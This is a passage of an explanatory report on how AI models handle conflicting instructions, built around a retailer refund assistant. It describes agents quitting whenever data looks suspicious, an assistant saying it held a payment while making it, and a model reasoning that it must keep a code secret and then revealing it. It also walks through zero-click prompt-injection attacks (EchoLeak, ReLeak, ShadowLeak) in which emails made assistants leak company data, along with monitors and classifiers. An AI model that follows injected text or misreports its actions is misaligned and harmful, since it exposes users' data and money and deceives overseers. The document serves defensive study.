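An instruction's position also affects whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and changed only their place, role and label. They collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed one of them obeyed the first. Under both OpenAI's procedure and Zhang and colleagues' tags, the later of two equal instructions should prevail. A retailer that puts the group's ban before the department's permission in one system prompt, expecting the permission to override the ban, could easily find that the model follows the ban instead.

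When the conflicting instructions were in separate messages, the results depended on the model. Qwen 3 models followed an operator's policy at the start of the context over conflicting later lines only 6% to 17% of the time. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank developers above users, did so 63% and 76% of the time. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed an opening policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same labelled text was in a user message. Laddha and colleagues can't fully explain this, because the system message also contains the tool descriptions. Their instructions were mostly single lines, and their results may not carry over to commercial models. They also found that at most 2.92% of replies mentioned or hedged about a conflict, so a company can't expect the assistant to report one.

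### Three places where a model can fail

A wrong answer alone does not show what caused it, so Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, read the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They separate three causes. The model may miss a relevant instruction. It may notice both instructions but rank them wrongly or fail to see that they conflict. Or it may rank them correctly but give an answer that does not follow that ranking.

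In the refund case, an assistant that missed the approval rule would never mention it in its reasoning. One that ranked the instructions wrongly would mention the rule but conclude that the customer can waive it. One that ranked them correctly but didn't act accordingly would conclude that it must hold the €840, then call the payment tool anyway. Moving the rule closer to the request may help with the first failure, and stating more clearly whose instructions take priority may help with the second, but only a check on the action itself addresses the third.

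Kariyappa and Suh adapted IHEval by inserting zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting request. They tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 541 rule-following conflicts and 1,860 safety conflicts at each length. Longer conversations generally led to more failures. On rule-following conflicts, Qwen at first failed mostly by ranking the instructions wrongly, but as the conversation grew it increasingly missed the system prompt's instruction. When the models failed on safety conflicts, Qwen had mostly ranked the instructions wrongly, while Claude had mostly reached the right conclusion and then violated it. In one safety example, a model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code, then included the code in its answer.

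This method needs a written record of the model's reasoning, which commercial providers may not supply. Kariyappa and Suh treat that record as imperfect evidence of what the model computed. Still, the method gives an auditor more information than a pass or fail result.

### Repairs while the model is running

Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma to answer only in English and later had a user ask for French. With one exchange in between, Gemma kept to English in 61.7% of cases, and with eight it never did. Yet when asked directly whether the request conflicted with its instructions, Gemma almost always said that it did. This suggests a repair, because Gemma could detect the conflict but did not use that ability while answering.

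The same model therefore ran a second time as a monitor. An input monitor checks for conflicts while the main answer is being written, and if it finds one, the system discards the draft and starts again with a warning. An output monitor reads the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if the draft breaks a higher-priority instruction. The output monitor can catch all three kinds of failure, and it cut rule-following failures by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Results on safety conflicts improved less, partly because the monitor accepted refusals that quoted the protected text. The output monitor increased the typical response time by 48%, against 17% for the input monitor. For an assistant that makes payments, the delay seems worth accepting if the check happens before the tool call.

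Zeng and colleagues intervene inside the model. As a model reads its context, it stores numbers called value vectors for each token, and components called attention heads combine them to produce the next word. For each head, their method calculates how much the privileged passage contributes to the first word of the answer, φ_A, and how much the conflicting passage contributes, φ_B. Where φ_B exceeds φ_A by more than a small margin, it adjusts the stored values *v*:

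*v* → (1 + γ₊)*v* for tokens in the privileged passage

*v* → (1 − γ₋)*v* for tokens in the conflicting passage

The two γ values set the strength of the adjustment. With the adjustment, Llama-3.1-70B's compliance with the system instruction rose from 4.9% to 92.0% on one group of Control Illusion conflicts. Adding a sentence saying that the model must always follow the instruction raised compliance to only 31.7%.

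*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller success with a related technique. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but the researchers could predict from its internal state which side it would follow, and by changing that state they raised compliance with the system from 13.2% to 53.0%. They tried this on one model and four conflicts. Both techniques require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an API can't use them. Zeng and colleagues' method also requires knowing which two passages conflict, and finding them in a long context may be the harder problem.

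### Stating the order in the system prompt

Adding a rule to the system prompt is much easier, and most companies will try it first. McCauley and colleagues tested three strengths of wording. Models followed a plain rule over the user's instructions in 78.3% of cases. Adding clauses, including one telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised this to 93.2%. The strongest version also specified the exact refusal to give, and the score fell to 85.0%. Answers now had to include that refusal to pass, so the drop does not show that models broke the original rule more often.

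A detailed warning about tool results raised the average score from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the benefit varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both scored about 31% without a warning. With the detailed warning, Grok scored 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%.

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of conflicts between an agent's saved memory and its written procedures. A line at the top of the system prompt gave the procedures absolute precedence. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of runs that followed them rose from 77% to 92% for questions about permissions, but for factual questions it went from 52% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper calls such a rule "a bias, not a guarantee". The line also turned a refusal into compliance in most runs, although it did not mention safety or permissions. An operator who writes "always follow the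 refund policy above everything else" should check what else the assistant now does because it is written in a document.

Extra wording may also be redundant on a well-trained model. Guo and colleagues found that several added safeguards made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After they trained the model, the same safeguards added little robustness and reduced capability more, and some reduced both.

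### Refusing more, or telling cases apart

An assistant can improve its score on a test made up only of conflicts by refusing more requests of every kind, just as a manager who rejects every refund never approves a bad one. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate this general tendency to refuse from the ability to tell which requests should be refused. They use signal detection theory, a method for studying how people or machines distinguish a signal from noise.

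They let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *FA* the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.95) is about 1.64. They then calculate

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

A higher *d*′ means the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower *c* means it is more likely to refuse any request, safe or unsafe.

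Gupta and Tanwisuth tried eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity, on 13 models. Clearer prompts with a fallback rule lowered *c* from 0.506 to 0.363, but *d*′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference within the range of chance. Changing the model affected *d*′ far more than rewriting the prompt did. Cost limited the three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 28 to 30 requests each, so there is less evidence about them than about the other models. The requests were about harmful content rather than conflicts of authority, but the calculation applies to both, and the retailer can use it on its own results.

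### A small test for the refund assistant

Suppose the retailer writes 20 scenarios with different products, customers and wording. Each has two versions that differ only in the refund amount, and in both the customer tells the assistant to pay without a manager's approval. In the first, the refund is €840, so the instruction conflicts with the policy and the assistant should hold the payment. In the second, the refund is €440. The policy requires no approval below €500, so the instruction doesn't conflict with it and the assistant should pay. An assistant that holds the payment just because the customer's instruction looks suspicious will fail the second version.

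A third version, with an €840 refund, no approval and no such instruction, is a useful control. If the assistant pays that refund too, it is not applying the policy at all, and the order of authority is not the problem.

The retailer runs each version ten times, because a model can answer the same request differently on different occasions. That makes 200 runs with a conflict and 200 matching runs without one. It counts payments from the tool calls, since an assistant may say that it has held a payment and make it anyway. Paying the €840 is wrongful obedience, and withholding the €440 is wrongful refusal. These invented counts compare three setups:

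| Setup | €840 paid | €440 withheld | Wrongful obedience | Wrongful refusal | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 24 of 200 | 6 of 200 | 12% | 3% | 3.06 | 0.35 |
| Prompt with a stern warning | 10 of 200 | 16 of 200 | 5% | 8% | 3.05 | −0.12 |
| Different model | 10 of 200 | 6 of 200 | 5% | 3% | 3.53 | 0.12 |

For the original prompt, *H* is the share of €840 refunds that the assistant withheld, 176 ÷ 200 = 0.88, and *FA* is 6 ÷ 200 = 0.03. So *d*′ = 1.175 − (−1.881) = 3.06. If either share is 0 or 1, *z* has no finite value, and Gupta and Tanwisuth correct for this by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total before dividing.

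The stern warning reduces wrong decisions from 30 to 26, but *d*′ is almost the same, so the assistant has become more reluctant to pay without getting better at recognising the conflict. The retailer may still prefer the warning, because wrongly holding €440 delays a payment, whereas the retailer may never recover €840 that was wrongly paid. The different model makes fewer mistakes of one kind and no more of the other.

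Even if 200 independent runs produced no wrongful payment, the true rate of wrongful payments could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. Ten runs of the same scenario are not fully independent, so adding new scenarios is more useful than repeating old ones. Some should place the policy earlier or later in the context, or add several harmless exchanges before the request, because both changes affected the results in the published tests. The retailer should also repeat the whole set whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the way the harness assembles the context.

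## Finding instructions hidden in documents, email and tool replies

In the refund test, the customer states the improper instruction openly in the chat. Someone attacking another person's assistant has to put the instruction in material the assistant will read, such as an email or a shared file, and the user may never see it. Researchers have successfully attacked office products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Atlassian this way. Their reports are good evidence of what hidden instructions can do, but much weaker evidence of how often attackers use them.

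### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files, internal websites and chat history and adding the best matches to its context. Anyone can add text to those mailboxes by sending an email. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that one email from outside could make Copilot send company data to an attacker. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called the flaw "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. The attack worked if the employee asked Copilot a question and its search returned the email.

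An outsider's email has no authority under any of the rankings described earlier, but Copilot followed the email's instructions as if they had come from the employee, and used the employee's access to company data to do so. The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, retrieved documents, and preloaded details such as the user's and organisation's names. Ravia calls this a scope violation, meaning that text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. The idea is useful to an auditor because it doesn't depend on how the text is worded. An email may reasonably affect Copilot's summary of that email, but it should not affect what Copilot does with other documents.

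Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that customers could have used to block the attack before the fix. Microsoft confirmed that the attack had affected no customers.

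GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711, with severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Both rated it equally easy to exploit, but Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and might include some tampering, whereas the national database counted only the loss of confidential data. A company that sets repair deadlines by severity score should check whose score it is using.

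### ReLeak and other cases

Aim's researchers now work as Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks. On 3 December 2026, their colleague Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click flaws in Copilot. As before, the attack entered through an email, which sat unread in the inbox until the employee made a legitimate request and Copilot retrieved it. Copilot then treated the email's instructions as the employee's own. Copilot could reach work emails, chats and files, and the three flaws let that data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code, respectively. Microsoft had documented a block on outbound traffic from Copilot's sandbox, a closed environment, but the block failed.

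*Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and that Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in saying this, but its evidence is hard to dismiss because the same team got in by the same route about eighteen months after publishing the first flaw.

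*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can browse the web and read a connected Gmail account. The security company Radware found that instructions hidden in an email could make the agent collect sensitive data from the inbox and send it to an attacker. The data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so a company that monitored only its own browsers and machines might not have detected the leak. OpenAI received the report in June 2025, fixed the flaw in early August and acknowledged the repair in September.

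Some injected text arrives through a link rather than a document. In June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that needed one click on a link and exposed emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. It combined prompt injection with two conventional web flaws. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reported that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address and that the victim did not have to type anything. In August, Mascellino's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (2026) reported that Atlassian had fixed a flaw of this type in its Rovo assistant.

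If an application turns text from a link into a request, the model receives it in the user's role, with the user's authority. A defence that examines only retrieved documents will miss that request. Harness maintainers need to ensure that a request the user did not type has no authority until the user confirms it.

Settings can also protect less than their names suggest. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrated another attack on Rovo, using indirect injection and requiring no click. The attack captured support tickets and internal documents even though the organisation had restricted web search. An administrator who set that restriction would probably have assumed that data could no longer leave that way.

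### Text found and harm done

The published accounts of EchoLeak, ReLeak and ShadowLeak report no known victims. They show that the attacks were possible, but not how many attackers have tried them. The possibility of an attack is enough reason to fix a product.

That question cannot be answered from severity records either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of EchoLeak in June 2025. GCVE also displays an automated forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. In November 2026, eighteen months after the repair, that forecast still ranked EchoLeak above about 94% of listed flaws. Microsoft reports that indirect injection is one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities people send it, but those reports come from researchers, and criminals may well use different techniques.

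Injected text also appears outside research, and it can come from reputable companies. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company had used the prompts as an anti-abuse measure. Even with good reasons to look for abuse, a supplier has no authority to instruct a customer's agent. A filter that exempted well-known suppliers would have let these prompts through.

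To measure its exposure, the retailer needs to count separately the injections it receives, those the assistant obeys and those that cause a loss. Suppose that in one month it receives 10,000 customer letters, of which 10 contain an instruction aimed at the assistant. The assistant obeys one and calls the payment tool, but the payment system rejects the call because no manager has approved it. The retailer could truthfully report 10 injections, 1 injection or none, depending on which count it uses. Someone scanning public web pages can count only the injections present in the text, because they do not know which systems read the pages or what those systems did next. Similarly, when Microsoft classifies reports, it treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact.

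### Marking untrusted text

One group of defences helps the model recognise which text it should not obey. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, changes the untrusted text before it enters the context and explains the change in the system prompt. It has three forms. Delimiting puts a random string before and after the text, which an attacker cannot easily forge. Datamarking inserts a special symbol throughout the text, so that every part of a long document is marked. Encoding converts the whole text into a standard code that the model can read but that looks nothing like ordinary instructions.

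In each case the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text, but the model may follow them anyway. Marking does not detect attacks, so it raises no alert when one succeeds. It can also damage legitimate work. A model that has to decode a letter before summarising it may summarise it less accurately, particularly if the model is weak. Microsoft acknowledges that the three forms of marking involve trade-offs between ease of use, protection and performance on the task.

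Marking can also mislabel a document that the assistant should follow. If the harness marks everything retrieved as text to disobey, it marks the refund policy too, and the assistant could reasonably conclude that the €500 limit doesn't apply to it. The harness should therefore mark text according to whether the operator has given its source authority, and leave the refund policy unmarked only when it comes from the policy store.

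### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier is a separate model that reads text and estimates whether it contains an attack. Microsoft trains its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new techniques appear. When Prompt Shields flags text, the application must block it or take another precaution. The security team can see the alert alongside its other alerts.

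Copilot already had a classifier of this kind when Aim Labs tested it, but the EchoLeak email got through. Ravia points out that a reader could have taken the email's instructions as meant for its human recipient. Ordinary business email is full of instructions to people, so a classifier has to predict which of them an assistant might obey. He adds that good training data is scarce, because an injection can be about any subject and in any language or tone. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which classifiers detected known attacks better than fixed rules did, but performed much worse on variations they had not seen.

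False alarms are less dramatic but more frequent. Ahmed and colleagues' defence, which includes a classifier, wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless material. Suppose the retailer applies a filter with that false positive rate to its 10,000 letters, and the filter catches 9 of the 10 that contain an injection. It would also flag about 480 of the 9,990 harmless letters. A member of staff would have to read about 489 letters to find 9 attacks, so fewer than 2% of the alerts would be real. Most people would stop reading carefully after a week or two.

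This happens because attacks are rare. A better catch rate would hardly help, since staff would still have 480 false alarms if the filter caught all 10 attacks. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.5% would leave about 50, which one person could handle.

If the system discards a flagged letter, it stops the attack but also loses the refund claim, because the order number and the description of the fault were in the same letter. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, criticises PromptGuard, another detection tool, for discarding whole emails. Sending the letter to an employee is slower but keeps the customer's information.

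### Checking the proposed action

A system can examine what the model is about to do instead of judging the text. If a user asks for a summary of an email and the agent tries to forward the user's files to an unknown address, the action doesn't serve the request, whatever the email's wording. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology built a system called PIPETTE, in which agents are trained to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. Microsoft's TaskTracker monitors the model's internal activations, which change when injected text draws the model away from its task.

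The check misses attacks whose goal resembles the user's. In the refund case, a check against the customer's request alone would approve paying the €840, because the payment serves that request. The retailer also has to compare the action with the operator's rules, which here means checking whether a manager has approved the payment. Some attacks involve no action that a check could stop, as when a letter leads the assistant to give the manager a false summary.

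False alarms arise because users rarely list every step they want. Someone who asks an agent to deal with the requests in an email has authorised actions that only the email describes. A strict check would block some of these actions, while a loose one would let the email's text determine what counts as the user's intent. Zorz reports that standard training methods can also teach agents to quit whenever data looks suspicious, which stops the user's work along with the attack.

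PIPETTE seems to have avoided this. One model, Qwen3-4B, completed 61.86% of tasks without attacks before the training and 64.95% after it. On a set of 97 tasks, that would be a rise from 60 to 63, which suggests only that the training did no harm.

### Combining the methods

Microsoft uses all of these defences together and expects some attacks to get past them. Careful system prompts and marking make an injection less likely to work, and the classifier catches some of what remains, but these probabilistic defences cannot rule out a successful attack. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does, but it regards deterministic detection of injected text as an open research problem. It therefore applies deterministic defences later in the process, by restricting which data Copilot may use and blocking known ways of sending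 data out. Where a risk remains, the user has to approve the action. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email but the user must send it.

Ahmed and colleagues tested a defence that combines three layers. The first screens the user's message with fixed patterns and a classifier, the second ranks text by its source as the harness assembles the context, and the third checks the answer before the user sees it. They tested chatbots built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B with 5,080 harmless and hostile samples. Attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time with no defence, 38.6% with the best single-layer alternative and 11.3% with all three layers. The typical delay was only 61 milliseconds. The models are old and some attacks still worked, but the case for combining layers is convincing.

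A second filter adds little against an attacker who can keep revising one message until it passes every filter. Multiplying the error rates of separate layers can therefore overstate the protection they give. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% should pass both, but this assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. EchoLeak got past the classifier, the removal of external links, the browser's restrictions on where images could come from, and Copilot's practice of naming its sources. Ravia notes that these defenses were considered best practice.

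A deterministic block also guarantees protection only against the methods its designers anticipated. After a report by the researcher Johann Rehberger, Microsoft blocked a method of sending data out through images, and it says it looks for variants whenever it repairs a flaw. One of the three ReLeak flaws nevertheless used an image address. The block was still useful because it forced attackers to find another route. Microsoft's account gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms for any layer, so a customer that relies on these layers has to measure those rates on its own material.

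### Testing with attacks that adapt

AgentDojo, released in 2024 by Debenedetti and colleagues, gave researchers a common way to make such measurements. It contains 97 everyday tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat software, and combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. The injected text is placed in data that a tool returns to the agent. A tester records whether the agent completes the task without an attack, whether it completes the task during an attack, and whether the attacker's goal succeeds. An agent that abandons its task whenever it encounters odd text can stop attackers from succeeding but will score poorly on completing tasks during an attack.

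AgentDojo is now mostly outdated as a test of how well agents resist prompt injection, at least with its standard attacks. Off-the-shelf injections succeeded against PIPETTE's agents in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on average. A developer can reach a figure like that by defending against known attacks. A real attacker can study the defence, change the message and try again, so testers need to adapt their attacks in the same way.

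In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks had defeated 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. Human attackers are also useful for testing defences. Microsoft ran a public competition, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 people tried to get past its defences, and released the roughly 370,000 prompts they wrote.

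In an adaptive test, the retailer gives a tester the list of defences, a fixed number of attempts and feedback on each attempt. The tester should work on a copy of the system with a payment tool that moves no money. A claim that an assistant withstood an attack means little without the number of attempts the tester was allowed.

### More attacks in training, weaker defence

Developers often collect successful attacks and retrain the model to resist them, and vendors advertise the size of these collections. In November 2026, PIPETTE found that a larger collection could produce a weaker defence.

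Zorz reports that researchers used two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on Qwen3-4B in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. Under the worst of the three, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), and the other copy failed on 11 (27.5%).

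A difference of eight tasks could be partly due to chance. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't establish a general rule. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against the unprotected model, so the figures are much higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. Both copies also appear to have improved on the original, so the study gives no reason to stop training on attacks, but it does undermine the practice of judging that training by the number of attacks.

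The researchers attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a technique that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools are supposed to produce varied attacks, but they measure variety by wording, and RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could meet the requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of examples may then learn to resist only a handful of techniques. PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding a new one.

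An auditor can ask how many distinct attack techniques a vendor's training set contains and how the vendor told them apart. Results on a technique the vendor left out of training are also worth requesting, because a detector trained on many versions of the same few attacks would score well on reworded versions of them even if it missed new ones.

### Comparing published rates

Attack success rates appear in research papers, in vendors' advertising and in system cards, the reports that AI companies publish with new models. It is natural to put the numbers in order and choose the model with the lowest. Four recent results show why this doesn't work:

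| Test | Systems | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCauley and colleagues | 32 model configurations with tools | Prepared scenarios, five runs each | Models kept to the user's request over a tool result in 69.6% of cases |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Chatbots on three older models | Prepared direct and indirect attacks | 11.3% succeeded against the full defence |
| PIPETTE, standard attacks, in Zorz | Two small models | Off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo | Fewer than 0.5% of attempts succeeded |
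| PIPETTE, adaptive attacks, in Zorz | Three models | About 250 rewrites on 40 known weak spots | Up to 10% of tasks failed |

The first result is the share of scenarios in which the model did the right thing, and some of the failures were misreported facts rather than stolen data or unauthorised payments. The second is a share of prepared attacks. PIPETTE's standard result is a share of attempts, while its adaptive result is the share of tasks that failed at least once in a long series of attempts. The adaptive result would probably have been lower for the same models if the researchers had stopped after 10 rewrites.

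The systems tested also differ. A rate measured on a model alone may not apply to a product that adds a classifier, and a rate measured on a product may not apply to a company that uses the same model through an API without the product's protections. Even the ranking of models within one study can depend on the prompt, since a warning about tool results helped some of the models McCauley and colleagues tested far more than others.

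A company's system card can still show whether its new model did better than its old one, if the company used the same attacks on both. To choose between suppliers, the retailer should test the candidates itself with the same letters, tools and number of attempts. It should also count completed refunds, in case the model with the best score is just the one that refuses most often.

### Repeated attempts

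Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, meaning the assistant resists 99% of attacks, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − (0.99)¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Ten attempts give a 9.6% chance, 69 give an even chance and 300 give 95%. To keep the chance over 100 attempts below 5%, the retailer would need to reduce *p* to about 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts. Sending letters costs almost nothing, so an attacker can easily make 100 attempts.

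The formula also shows that comparing the two PIPETTE figures directly is misleading. An attack that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in 250 independent attempts. A model that fails on 10% of tasks after 250 attempts may therefore be more resistant to attack than one that fails 0.5% of the time on a single attempt.

Real attempts are seldom independent. If an attacker keeps sending the same letter, the model will often respond in much the same way, so later attempts add little. Weaknesses may also be concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose 2% of the retailer's refund categories have a flaw that lets through half of the attacks on them, and the rest are secure. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on one randomly chosen category have only about a 2% chance of succeeding even once, because 98% of categories are secure. An attacker who spreads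 the attempts across categories is far more likely to succeed.

PIPETTE's adaptive test is consistent with this kind of concentration. If each of the 250 attempts on a task had independently had a 1% chance of success, about 37 of the 40 tasks would have failed, but at most 4 did. A few tasks may have been weak and the others strong, or every attempt may have had about a 0.04% chance. The total doesn't show which, so testers should publish results for each task.

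Learning, however, raises the risk, because an attacker who can see why an attempt failed will make the next one better. If the chance of success were 1% for each of the first 50 attempts and 2% for each of the next 50, the chance of at least one success would be 78%, compared with 63% if it stayed at 1% throughout. Attackers can also share techniques, and because many customers use the same model, one discovery may work against all of them on the same day. Adding up each company's separate risk would not account for this.

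Even a mediocre classifier can help the retailer limit the number of attempts. Suppose each hostile letter has a 1% chance of succeeding unnoticed, a 50% chance of triggering an alert and a 49% chance of failing without one. If the first alert sends all later requests from that customer to an employee, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is at most 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.50), or about 2%, however many letters they send. This assumes that the attacker can't return under another name and that the chances stay the same. An innocent customer who triggers a false alarm will wait longer for a refund, so an employee's review is a better response than closing the account.

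## Keeping out-of-date policies from deciding the answer

An assistant can ignore every injected instruction and still wrongly pay the €840 because a search returned the retailer's 2024 policy. That policy is a superseded document, meaning a genuine document whose rule the company has since replaced. Neither a provenance check nor a filter for injected instructions will catch it, because it really did come from the retailer.

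Most companies keep old policies, partly because auditors may need them, so current and old versions are often stored and searched together. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test of question answering over company documents, includes conflicts between such versions. If the search returns only the old version, the assistant will report outdated information as fact, and nothing in its context will contradict it.

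### Why search does not separate old from current

Retrieval software usually converts each passage into a list of numbers and does the same with the question. It then ranks passages by cosine similarity, which for a question **A** and a passage **B** is

cos θ = (**A** · **B**) ÷ (‖**A**‖ ‖**B**‖)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction, as they tend to when the texts share a subject. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) points out that this measure cannot determine whether a passage is still valid. The retailer's two refund policies may differ only in a year and an amount. Their scores will then be almost equal, and incidental differences in wording will determine which comes first.

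Naming the version in the question may not help the search find the right page. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, asked about a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. The setting was introduced in version 2.1, so only the pages for later versions described it. The search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven.

A notice that withdraws a rule can be hard to find because it often uses different words from the rule. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), a search about a security flaw ranked the release note announcing its repair 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents. A memo that withdraws a refund rule under the heading "Changes to delegated authority" could rank just as low when a customer asks for their money back.

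Even if the search finds both versions, the model may choose the wrong one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two Qwen models on questions whose current answer was already in the context. Both models became less accurate when the obsolete answer replaced an unrelated statement in the context. Whenever this turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had chosen the obsolete value. Models also often fail to notice conflicts between sources. The best of the 13 models tested in *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) recognised factual conflicts in only 44.3% of cases.

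### Stale-document poisoning

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured the problem most directly in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (they are a different team from the Ahmed and colleagues who tested the three-layer defence). They collected 317 verified reversals, cases in which one official answer replaced another: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. They then tested how often an outdated document made a model abandon a correct answer.

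Let *E* be the set of questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval. For question *i*, let *y*ᵢ* be the current answer and *ŷ*ᵢ the model's answer after it reads the outdated document. The poisoning rate is

*P* = (1 ÷ |*E*|) × Σ 𝟙[*ŷ*ᵢ ≠ *y*ᵢ*], summed over the questions in *E*

where 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Questions that the model already got wrong are left out, so *P* counts only the errors that retrieval introduced.

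On medical questions, *P* was 30% for Llama-3.1-8B and 37% for Qwen2.5-7B when the outdated document was only placed in the context. When Ahmed and colleagues also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, *P* rose to 66% and 75%. In each model, the added instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

With that instruction, four open models had poisoning rates between 17% and 91%, depending on the model and the subject. For platform policy, the range was 41% to 54%. Larger models were not consistently safer. Without retrieval, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of questions correctly in every subject, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It did better in law, where 12 of 46 answers were overturned, and in platform policy, where 2 of 15 were, though these samples are small.

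When the researchers supplied the current medical document instead, the same four models each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions, so they were not simply bad at using documents.

These figures don't apply directly to the retailer. Ahmed and colleagues built their documents from dated official sources, typically as a single line with a year and a recommended approach, and none was an internal company policy. The retailer's position is probably worse, because a model may have learned the answer to a medical question in training, which gives it some basis for rejecting an old document, but no model learned the retailer's refund limit that way. The retailer also can't drop the instruction to follow the policy, because that instruction gives the policy its authority.

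### A date is not an end date

Printing the date on each document seems an obvious repair, so Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 50 of the reversals. They showed a model the same old document twice and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. On one date the document still applied, and on the other it did not. Let *R*(1) be the share of old answers while the document was valid and *R*(0) the share after its replacement. The applicability gap is

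*G* = *R*(1) − *R*(0)

A model would score 1 if it always followed the document while it was valid and never afterwards, and 0 if it ignored the change of date.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

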